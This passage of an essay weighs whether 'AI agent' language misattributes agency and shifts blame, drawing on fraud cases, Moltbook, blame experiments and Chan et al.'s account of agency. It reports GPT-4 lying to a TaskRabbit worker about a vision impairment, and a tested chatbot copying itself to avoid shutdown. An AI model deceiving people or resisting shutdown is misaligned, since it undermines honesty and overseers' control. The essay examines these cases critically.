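Leufer gives a better example in an earlier call for suggestions, which the Mozilla Foundation also published. Instead of "an AI system has discovered a new type of drug", he would write that a team of researchers used machine learning to help speed up the discovery. This names the people and still tells the reader what the machine contributed. For the refund case, a similar headline might be "Airline let untested software reject 1,200 valid claims". The shorter "Airline rejects 1,200 valid claims" is also true, but it leaves out that nobody at the airline chose the boarding-pass rule.

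Some of the advice Leufer passes on to journalists is also less absolute than "AI has no agency". One guideline, from the website Skynet Today, is not to "imply autonomy where there is none". To follow it, a journalist has to find out where there is some autonomy. He also quotes the writer Astra Taylor, who complains that the phrase "robots are taking our jobs" gives technology an agency it doesn't "(yet?)" possess.

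When the site was new, a ZDNet article predicted that it would fail. The article argued that people believe myths about AI because nobody has explained the science to them, so they will ignore the correction and return to the myth. ZDNet blamed journalists, companies and scholars for this. It did not dispute the tool claim, and argued that AI lacks agency because it runs on computers, which are tools.

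The article gives no evidence for its prediction, and knowing the science doesn't seem to protect people very well from being misled. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had led AI at Tesla, helped spread a post by a human posing as an AI agent. Whether better wording changes whom readers blame is a separate question, which researchers have tested. Critics are still trying to correct the wording. A 2026 article in The Conversation argues that misleading metaphors about AI weaken regulation and accountability.

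### The work behind the data

Good evidence supports the claim about labour. Leufer borrows Taylor's word "fauxtomation" for products that look automated but rely on hidden human work. Voice assistants are one of his examples. Companies present them in human terms, while human reviewers listen to samples of the recordings to find the software's mistakes. Some reviewers have heard couples having sex, conversations with doctors and drug deals.

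The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri named this kind of labour in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. In one of their examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, so his new photograph doesn't match the one on file. The software sends both pictures to a worker in India, who has seconds to decide whether they show the same man. The driver and his passenger never learn that she was involved. In *The Nooscope Manifested* (2020), Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler argue more broadly that machine learning still depends on human workers, because people produce, select and label the data that the systems learn from.

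The pay can be very low. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. They worked for Sama, a contractor for OpenAI. OpenAI wanted the labels for a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT.

*Time*'s findings raise questions about what Sama and OpenAI owed these workers, but they are little evidence about whether the resulting model is an agent. Labelling is more like teaching than like doing the job, and a person who learned everything from badly paid teachers still acts. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* concludes, more moderately, that nobody can draw a sharp line around machine agency because much of it results from human action that the design process has made invisible. On this view, people and machines share the agency,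 and the machine's part is real but smaller than it looks.

It is a different matter when people do the job itself and customers think a machine is doing it.

### Nate

The shopping app Nate promised to let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. Its AI was supposed to choose the right size, fill in the address and payment details and complete the purchase. Albert Saniger, who founded the company in about 2018, told investors that the app could transact "without human intervention" except in certain "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million.

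In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases, and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed them by hand. Prosecutors say that Saniger knew this, told employees to keep the figure secret and restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed it. These are accusations, not a court's findings.

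Earlier reporting was less uniform. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud* cites sources from 2022 who said that Nate had handled 60% to 100% of its transactions manually during 2021. The two accounts may be compatible, because a purchase made by a simple bot was neither manual nor the work of the AI Saniger had advertised. Prosecutors say he had engineers build such bots in autumn 2021 to get through the holiday season, after telling people that Nate did not use what he called "dumb bots".

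If the allegations are true, Nate fits the critics' account almost perfectly, because the agency that Saniger attributed to AI when he pitched investors was the contractors'. Nate did buy AI from another company and hire data scientists to improve it, but prosecutors say the AI never became able to complete purchases consistently.

### Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and other sensors track what they pick up, and software charges them for it. In April 2024 a story spread that this automation was an illusion. Singh reported in the newspaper *Business Standard* that Amazon relied on 1,000 workers in India "to do the job manually".

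The Information, which first wrote about the workers, thought others had distorted its story. According to its article *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, its reporters had found nearly a year earlier that Amazon employed more than 1,000 people in India as of mid-2022 whose work included labelling images and video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but agreed that its staff did both kinds of work.

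*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives The Information's figure of about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. Amazon (2024) denies that anyone watches live video of shoppers to write their receipts and says the software produces them automatically.

The denial and the figure can both be true, because a reviewer might confirm the software's answer, correct it, or supply one where the software had none. The 700 reviews show that Amazon was a long way from trusting its system, but we would need to know how often reviewers changed the result to judge how much of the work the software was doing.

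In January 2026 Amazon announced that it was closing its own Go and Fresh shops, where it had developed and shown off the system. Storyboard18's *Amazon to shut Go and Fresh stores* reports that Amazon gave economic reasons and said it would keep offering the technology to other businesses, such as stadium concession stands.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its members seemed to be debating their own consciousness, declaring humanity obsolete and founding a religion about crustaceans. Elon Musk said it marked the "very early stages of the singularity". Karpathy shared a post that called for private spaces where humans couldn't read the bots' messages to each other. According to Business Today (2026), *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post.

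People could easily pose as AI agents on Moltbook. The site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI, and researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 agents per person.

Critics at the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 saw everything about Moltbook as hype. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes *MIT Technology Review*'s description of the bots' posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". It also quotes Cobus Greyling, who works for a company that builds agents, saying that nothing happens on Moltbook "without explicit human direction".

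Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people were directing the agents. The software behind the agents wakes each one at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. When a person tells an agent to post immediately, that rhythm is disturbed. So Li took the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. An account with gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours scores about 0.2. An account with three gaps of six minutes and one of nearly 16 hours has the same average gap but scores well above 1.

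Li classed accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Six themes made Moltbook famous, including consciousness, the religion and the hostility to humans. Li could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous account.

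The timing is only indirect evidence, however, because a person can write a script that posts exactly on schedule, and an agent that finds nothing to answer for a day may post irregularly. Li found no significant relationship between the timing scores and either the content of the posts or the owners' Twitter profiles. The main test is therefore a shutdown of about 44 hours. In the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li explains this by saying that the regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage and log them in again. But Li also says that regular accounts surged over the next few days because they needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the first explanation.

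"Human-influenced" also covers different degrees of involvement. A person may have typed the whole post, or may have told the agent to write something about religion and left the rest to the model. Li attributes 118,199 comments on 5 February to four accounts that one person probably controlled. That is more than one comment a second, so nobody could have written them by hand or even read them all. Somebody decided to flood the forum but can't have decided what each comment would say.

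Greyling is therefore right if "direction" includes setting up an agent and telling it how to behave, but probably wrong if he means that a person directed each post. Nobody knows exactly what share of the posts people directed. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) later found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days. That rate suggests a machine, but the study did not verify that the accounts it examined were non-human.

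### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". In *AI is not an agent*, an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant. One of Harari's favourite stories, told on television and in the *New York Times*, is about a test of OpenAI's GPT-4. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares his version with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test.

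| Harari's telling | What the human testers supplied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 had to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and couldn't. | The task, which was to hire a person to open an account with a service called 2Captcha and share the login details |
| It went to TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. | A TaskRabbit account, the false name "Mary Brown", a credit card, and people to operate the site for it |
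| It asked a worker to solve the captcha. | A reminder, when the model lost track halfway through, that it couldn't solve captchas but the worker could |
| The worker asked whether it was a robot, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. | No help that Quanta Magazine mentions |

Harari's version closely follows the one in OpenAI's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's training and failures. OpenAI left out the prompts and the human help. Quanta Magazine suspects that companies like such stories because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. The details are easy to get wrong, even for sceptics, and in April 2026 the magazine had to correct its description of how the testers had guided the model.

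Most of the apparent initiative came from the testers, but the lie about the vision impairment seems to have been the model's own. Quanta Magazine plays this down, arguing that chatbots produce likely text and that poor eyesight is a likely reason for a woman called Mary Brown to need help with a captcha. That may well be where the excuse came from, but it doesn't show that the model wasn't pursuing a goal. The excuse kept the job going, when an honest answer might have ended it. Like the boarding-pass rule, it served a goal people had set in a way nobody had specified. The model needed so much help that this one test is poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone, but what the humans did doesn't explain everything that happened.

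The testers played a larger part in another story that Quanta Magazine examines. In 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server because, he said, it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The magazine cites transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which people had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost". They had also given it a made-up company email with news of its imminent shutdown and details of how it might copy itself, so it had little left to work out.

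Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a different source, a system card from Anthropic. He also made much the same argument as Omohundro had about the chess robot, and applied it to "any sufficiently intelligent agent" that can set itself subgoals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed. She pointed out that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources to make sure that nobody can stop them. Her example fairly challenges Hinton's "any", but researchers have to test whether a particular system behaves like the person with the coffee.

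### What a hidden human proves

If prosecutors are right about the call centre in the Philippines, Saniger's claims about Nate were false, but that alone would not show that no AI system has agency. The Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton shown to European audiences in the late 18th century, was a fraud with a human player hidden inside, but real chess-playing machines were built later. IBM's computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also had people behind it, including grandmasters who had advised its programmers, but the program worked out its moves during play.

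So it matters when the people did their work and how much they left undecided. One way to find out is to ask what would happen if they stopped. By the prosecutors' account, Nate would have completed hardly any purchases without its contractors and bots. Just Walk Out would still produce receipts, if Amazon is right, though presumably with more mistakes. If the labellers in the refund case all resigned, the agent would still reject claims. Running unattended doesn't make something an agent, since factory robots do that too, but a company shouldn't credit the work to AI if its product stops working when the workers leave.

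Mitchell thinks that people overestimate AI and engage in a lot of "magical thinking" about it, but she also told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". A customer who lost her savings this way would want to know who gave the software access, as the critics urge. She would also want to know what the software did with the money and why, which a list of the people who built it would not tell her.

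## Experiments on whether agent language shifts blame

Critics of agent language predict that describing software as an agent leads people to blame its makers and users less. Researchers can test this by giving people the same facts in different words and asking who is responsible.

In the earliest work on blaming computers, in the mid-1990s, Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett interviewed 29 computer science students about harmful errors by computer systems. Of these students, 83% said that computers make decisions or have intentions, but only 21% consistently held the computer morally responsible. The survey *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people to explain their views of chatbots' agency. About 31% said that the humans behind the AI were in control, and about 30% said that a machine without consciousness can't be morally accountable. We can't learn from interviews and surveys like these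 whether wording changed anyone's mind.

### Agent language in what people read

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct tests of wording. They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix, and edited each into two versions. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". They described recommendation systems either as "smart engines" that make predictions or as algorithms that companies use to make predictions. The second wording mentions the people using the system, much as Leufer recommends on AI Myths.

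The final sample was 815 people in the United States with no background in computing. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages in one of the two styles. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harm in six short stories. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gives a wrong answer about allergies, and a customer has a life-threatening reaction.

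Before reading, people already tended to rank the user as most responsible and the AI as least. The wording made almost no difference to these rankings. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average change in rank differed between the two styles by at most about 0.02 for any of the three parties. Hou and colleagues calculated that their data were six to seven times as likely if wording has no effect on these rankings as they would be if it typically shifts them by about a quarter of a place.

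This is good evidence that reading agent language once, in a general text about AI, does little to shift blame. But the agent language was in the background reading, and everyone read the same stories about harm. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the situation that worries critics most, such as when an airline writes "our AI agent rejected your claim" just as the passenger is working out whom to complain to.

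The rankings may also be hard to change by any means. Another 97 people read alarming articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society worsened and they became less confident in safety testing, so one reading session can change opinions. But their rankings of users and developers hardly changed either. Ranking is a blunt measure, because someone who blames the developer a little less than before, but still blames it most, gives the same answer. Hou and colleagues also accept that years of exposure might change the rankings even though one session did not.

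### The portrait that an algorithm "created"

An earlier experiment did find an effect. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait produced with machine learning, for $432,500. Christie's told the public that an AI had created it. The money went to Obvious, a Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who had written code that Obvious apparently reused with few changes, got nothing.

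In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues gave about 320 people a story modelled on this case. Some read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

People who read about an AI artist held the human artist less responsible, but they held both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. The test statistics imply differences of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. The effects were somewhat larger when participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, at about 0.6 standard deviations for the artist and 0.5 for the technologist.

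Agent language helped the person who used the system, at least when there was a fine to pay, and hurt the person who built it, so it did not excuse the humans as a group. If the refund case worked the same way, the airline would benefit from writing "our AI agent" and the developer would have reason to object.

Epstein and colleagues themselves point out that this may not be an effect of wording, because the agent version also described the AI as taking independent actions. A reader who learns that the software did more of the work has a good reason to give the artist less credit, whatever words are used. *What Makes Creation Human* (2026) nevertheless cites the result as an effect of "linguistic framing". It also cites a 2025 experiment in which Paul Formosa and co-authors found that people give a creator less credit and responsibility as outside help increases, and that this doesn't depend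 entirely on whether the helper is an AI or a human. That makes it more likely that at least part of the effect came from the amount of help described in the story.

### Human-like descriptions and trust

Critics also predict that human-like descriptions make people trust software too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues, including the critic Emily Bender, tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They invented 16 products, such as a tutoring app and a self-driving lorry, and wrote two short pitches for each, one in human-like terms and one without them. They grouped the products into eight pairs. For each pair, 954 participants saw a human-like pitch for one product and a plain pitch for the other, then chose which they would trust more or which would give better output.

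Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like pitch, though some wording did seem to work for some products. In the first of the two main studies, verbs of thinking, such as "know" and "believe", attracted people to recommender systems and personal assistants. Of those who said they would trust a product called IntelliTrade more, 64% had seen its human-like pitch, compared with the half or so we would expect if wording made no difference. Verbs of action, such as "monitor" and "choose", are closer to the language in dispute, but they made little difference for the two self-driving vehicles, where the shares were 54% and 49%.

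The design makes any effect of wording hard to detect, because the products in a pair also differed in what they did, and participants often explained their choices by the stakes or by which product seemed the lesser evil. Trust is also only indirectly relevant to accountability. A passenger could distrust the airline's software completely and still think nobody at the airline was to blame for what the software decided.

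### When the machine does more

Changing what the AI does in a story shifts blame far more than changing how the writer describes it. In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 participants in Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of a story about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. They rated the blame of the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

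| What happens in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the user much less in the second row than in the first, which seems reasonable, since ordering a crime is worse than asking for money and having the AI commit a crime to get it. Critics worry instead that a different description will lead readers to excuse people who did exactly the same thing. Participants never fully excused the user, even when the AI had chosen the goal.

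In two follow-up experiments closer to the critics' concern, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests before releasing the AI, and a user who left it unsupervised. Participants blamed the developer heavily. The user's blame ratings fell, while the AI's hardly changed, even though participants could have given all three the maximum. If this is typical, Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to "follow the humans" may spread the blame among more people without taking much of it away from the software. In the refund case, a news story that mentioned the developer's role might lead readers to blame the airline's managers less.

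In the other follow-up, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user had again asked only for money, but average blame for the user was 28 instead of 50. The more technical account may have given readers more machinery to blame, which matters because many critics want the public to hear more about how these systems work. But the groups were recruited separately, so the comparison needs repeating with random assignment.

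People also judge machines and humans differently for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose hacking, blame for the hacker rose from 74 for the AI to 94 for the human. Results from other experiments differ on who gets more blame. Carro and Lagnado report that several studies found people blamed self-driving systems more than humans, but that in a farming scenario people blamed a robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision.

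### Taken from people, or added?

Accountability may not suffer when people blame an AI, if they still blame the humans just as much. To test this, researchers need to have participants rate each party separately, as Longin, Bahrami and Deroy did in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023). Their 746 participants read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility as another car approaches. An AI assistant could warn the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, but in half of the stories it was switched off. Participants rated each party's responsibility from −100 to 100.

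When there was a crash, people rated the AI 47 points higher if it had been switched on than if it had been off, and the driver 28 points lower. When the driver avoided a crash, the AI's rating was 137 points higher and the driver's 43 points lower, so the AI got much more credit for the near miss than blame for the crash. It made no difference whether the warning came as a voice or a vibration.

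Longin and colleagues then repeated the crash story with 194 new people and removed the AI label from the warning system. They conclude that responsibility moves away from the driver only when the system is AI, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Switching on the ordinary device still lowered the driver's rating by 17 points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 29), so the true effect is unlikely to be zero. With AI, the driver's rating fell by 28 points (roughly 17 to 38), and the two intervals overlap.

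The clear difference was in the machine's rating, which rose by 47 points with the AI label and fell by about 14 without it. The label therefore seems to have made people hold the machine much more responsible and the driver at most slightly less. Much of the drop in the driver's responsibility may come from having any warning system switched on.

Participants in both studies also agreed strongly that the device was a tool, yet many still held the AI responsible. This casts doubt on the hope that people will stop blaming AI once they learn that it is a tool.

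In a courtroom, though, blame often has to add up to 100%, and the AI can't be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

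About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Critics fear exactly this reasoning. Others reasoned differently, including one who gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

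Three participants happened to give identical answers about the manuscript at first, and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror in the second row gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. The juror in the third row kept the three human shares in the same proportion to one another, and the juror in the last row moved fault from the company to the victim and the user.

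In 73% of the 97 sets of answers that blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. The figure falls to 27% if we exclude increases that only kept the other parties' proportions the same. Which figure matters depends on who was responsible for the AI's share. At least part of the blame was misplaced in 73% of the sets if a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee, but in only 27% if we should treat the AI like a defendant who has dropped out of the case.

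Nguyen and colleagues' design can't show that blaming the AI adds to the total blame, because the total is fixed and every point given to the AI has to come from someone else's share. It does suggest that the AI's share doesn't come only from the company. Telling jurors that the AI can't be at fault may leave a victim worse off if they assign some of that fault to the victim instead, since in many American states a victim's share of the fault reduces their compensation.

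The experiments conflict on whether people blame an AI because they see it as human-like. In a separate study by Epstein and colleagues, people who saw the art system as more human-like held it more responsible, especially when there was a fine. They also held the technologist and the people whose pictures had trained it more responsible, and the artist no less so, so blame seems to have been added rather than shifted. Minjoo Joo's 2024 research, which Carro and Lagnado cite, found that seeing a mind in an AI increases blame for the AI and reduces the human's accountability. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no connection, with correlations of about 0.1. But they asked participants about the AI systems they use in daily life, not the one in the story, which may explain part of the difference.

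### Delegation changes what people do

Handing a task to a machine may also change a person's own behaviour. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with tasks in which participants could earn more by cheating. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others chose instructions for a machine that reported them.

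When people reported for themselves, about 95% were honest. When a machine reported for them and they could only set its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than four in five cheated at least partly. People also cheated more when they chose the machine's training data than when they had to write an explicit rule. Dishonesty therefore rose when people could get a false report without explicitly telling the machine to make one. This happened even when they had to delegate, so it can't be explained by dishonest people preferring to delegate.

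*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that machines did most of what people asked and often carried out fully dishonest instructions more readily than human agents did.

Köbis and colleagues varied how participants could instruct the machine and measured the participants' own conduct. People sometimes treat the results as evidence about agent language, but the study didn't vary how the machine was described or measure whom an observer would blame. Calling the machine a tool wouldn't remove the setting for profit. An unscrupulous airline could likewise tell its refund agent to keep payouts low without writing "reject valid claims". Critics are right to worry about people hiding behind machines in this way, but rewording headlines is unlikely to stop it.

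### How much does wording matter?

Agent language may shift some blame, but probably not much. The clearest shift, about a third of a standard deviation, comes from an experiment in which the events changed along with the words. When Hou and colleagues changed only the words, they detected no shift. Using agent language to describe the harm itself could have an effect anywhere between these two results.

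Much of the blame people give AI seems to be in addition to what they give humans, at least when they can rate each party separately. When a human does lose blame, it tends to be the person using the system. Developers lost none in these experiments, and they gained some in the art experiment. These results don't fit the claim that agent language protects everyone behind an AI system from blame, though it could still help a company avoid blame when it uses AI built by somebody else.

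All of these judgements about blame concern imagined cases, and most came from online participants who had lost nothing. In a September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues still call for controlled and long-term research on how the framing of AI affects people. An airline could run such a study by sending real passengers one of two versions of the same rejection letter, either from "our AI agent" or from "our refunds team, using software", and recording how many complain and to whom.

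## The 2023 rebuttal: agency in degrees, with humans still responsible

The experiments on blame measured how people react to agent language but didn't test whether that language is accurate. In 2023 Chan and colleagues argued that it is increasingly accurate.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a paper with 22 authors, appeared that June at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Chicago. Researchers in this field had spent years documenting the harm that companies and governments do with algorithms. Nissenbaum and her co-authors had revisited the four barriers to accountability at the same conference a year earlier. Chan and colleagues wanted the field to anticipate harm as well as document it. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do.

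### Four characteristics

Chan and colleagues don't draw a line between systems that have agency and systems that lack it. They name four characteristics, and a system has more agency the more it has of them, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal that people give it without anyone specifying how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
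- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which people have designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions about the distant future.

The words "as if" limit the definition of goal-directedness to how a system behaves, so a system can meet it without wanting anything.

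Their example is a literature review. A researcher with a search engine types queries, clicks on results, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. With a more agentic system, she would only type the topic, and the system would search the internet, choose the papers and write the review. WebGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to browse the web, could already do some of this. She would no longer have to say which papers were relevant, and Chan and colleagues add that she might no longer be able to. If the system left out the one study that contradicted the others, nobody would have decided to omit it, and she might never learn that it existed. The system's impact would still be fairly indirect, though, because the review has no effect until she reads and uses it.

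Chan and colleagues don't rate systems on a scale, so the ratings in this table are only illustrative.

| | Search engine | Factory robot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low | Low | High |
| Directness of impact | Low | High | High for payments, medium for rejections |
| Goal-directedness | Medium | Low | High |
| Long-term planning | Low | Low | Medium |

The search engine ranks pages by a learned estimate of what the user wants, but the user does everything else. The robot welds car doors without human intervention, repeating movements that an engineer programmed. The refund agent pays claims on its own, while an employee confirms the rejections, though 36 seconds may be too short to count as confirming. The agent has to look up records before deciding a claim and writing a letter, but it doesn't need to plan very far ahead because one passenger's claim hardly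 depends on another's.

Chan and colleagues deny that the factory robot has any agency, because it affects only its product. But none of their four definitions includes how far a system's effects spread, and the robot scores fairly high on directness as they define it. If agency comes in degrees, they should have said that the robot has very little, because it scores so low on the other three.

They also give no rule for combining the four characteristics. The refund agent rates higher than the search engine in every row, so it has more agency however we weigh them. The robot has a more direct impact than the search engine but is less goal-directed, so we can't say which of the two has more agency until someone decides how much each characteristic counts. (Timaite and Castelle would later object to treating agency as a quantity at all.)

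This gap does little to weaken the main argument, which requires only that systems are gaining in these respects. It matters more for the paper's proposal to set a threshold of agency and keep any system above it out of fields such as energy, finance, health care and criminal justice. A regulator would need either a set of weights or a separate limit for each characteristic. Chan and colleagues do suggest that researchers develop ways to measure agency, but a company could presumably stay under a single threshold by adding a step that requires a human click and changing nothing else.

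### The argument

Chan and colleagues concede most of what Leufer says on AI Myths. They "strongly agree" that human-like descriptions mystify the technology, encourage sociotechnical blindness, and obscure the often exploitative labour behind AI. But they reach the opposite conclusion about agency, which they call a reality "of increasing sociotechnical importance".

They can hold both views because they use "agency" in a narrow sense that leaves out consciousness, feelings and moral agency. A system may work out for itself how to reach a goal even if its owners exaggerate what it can do and underpay the people who label its data.

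They go further and argue that the problems critics describe are reasons to examine AI agency carefully. The cases in this report support that argument. When a company says that its AI made a decision, an investigator needs to know how much the company left to the AI. If prosecutors are right, the company behind the shopping app Nate left almost nothing to its AI, and the people to question were the founder and his contractors. The refund agent was left a great deal, so the investigator should ask why nobody tested it. Someone who assumes that AI never decides anything will find it hard to tell these cases apart.

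Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from bugs. A programmer who finds a bug can usually compare what the code does with what somebody meant it to do, and correct the faulty line. The boarding-pass rule was a mistake under the airline's policy, but no programmer had written the rule or specified what the agent should do instead, so there was no faulty line to correct.

Chan and colleagues then separate agency from responsibility, writing that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". This is plausible as a claim about who deserves blame, since the managers who skipped the trial run deserve the same blame whatever we call the software. It would be much less secure as a prediction about whom people will blame. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which people tended to hold developers, not fictional AI robots, morally responsible,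 but Carro and Lagnado's participants heavily blamed an AI that chose to hack bank accounts.

### Careless hiring

Chan and colleagues draw on principal–agent theory, which economists use to study delegation, to explain how something can be an agent while somebody else is responsible for what it does. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who has different incentives and different information. A shop owner who hires a manager doesn't tell him how to do every part of the job, and may not find out how he did it. Chan and colleagues treat people as the principals and software as the agent. They point out that principals can be responsible on behalf of their agents, as when an employer is liable for negligent hiring.

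Suppose a delivery company hires a driver without checking his record, which includes several drunk-driving convictions, and he hits a pedestrian while driving drunk. She can sue the company for hiring him. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, class this as primary liability, because the company itself failed to take reasonable care. Vicarious liability, by contrast, can apply even if the company chose and supervised him well.

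Negligent hiring is therefore a good example for Chan and colleagues, because the driver is an agent in every sense, including the moral one, and this does not excuse the company. An airline that puts untested software in charge of 10,000 claims is similarly careless. It could also be guilty of negligent supervision for giving one employee 800 rejections a day to check. Gabison and Xian think supervision will be the more likely issue when an AI agent passes parts of its task to other AI agents, because the person in charge never chose those other agents.

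But the example shows only that people *can* be responsible for what an agent does, because a careful employer isn't liable for negligent hiring. If the airline had tested the agent thoroughly and checked a good sample of its rejections, and it had still wrongly rejected 50 passengers, Matthias's worry that nobody deserves the blame would apply again. Chan and colleagues are right that calling the software an agent wouldn't move any blame onto it, but there may still be no human who deserves it.

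Another difficulty is foreseeability. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that under the American Law Institute's influential summary of agency law, a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent only if harm was foreseeable. Kolt doubts that this requirement suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The more a company leaves unspecified, the more easily it can claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. As with Matthias's lifts, this defence is weak if the company only had to foresee the general kind of harm. The airline could easily have foreseen that an untested system would reject some valid claims.

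Kolt also warns that a naive use of agency law could reward companies for controlling their AI less, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs can depend on how much control the principal exercises. An employer can also escape vicarious liability when an employee abandons the job to pursue his own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this rule to AI systems that drift away from their task, but pairs it with strict product liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay even if it was careful. Without an addition like this, people harmed by the systems that drift furthest might have nobody to sue.

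The comparison with employment is loose in other ways too. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that an AI agent has no single principal, because its trainers, its host, the application's developers and its users all shape what it does. It also points out that the threat of liability can't deter an AI agent. The refund agent has nothing to lose, unlike a driver, who has a reason to stay sober because he might lose his licence.

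Kolt would allocate liability by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the refund case, liability would fall on the airline and perhaps the developer, whether or not the software is an agent. Kolt's approach therefore supports Chan and colleagues' claim that humans remain responsible better than their own employment analogy does.

### Harms that come with agency

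Chan and colleagues think their concept of agency helps researchers notice some kinds of harm they might otherwise miss. It does this better for some of their examples than for others.

They begin with harms that build up slowly across a society. One example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have pushed up housing costs across the United States. The software recommended rents, and landlords decided whether to charge them. If it did raise rents, this was largely because so many landlords used the same product, which we can understand without mentioning the software's agency.

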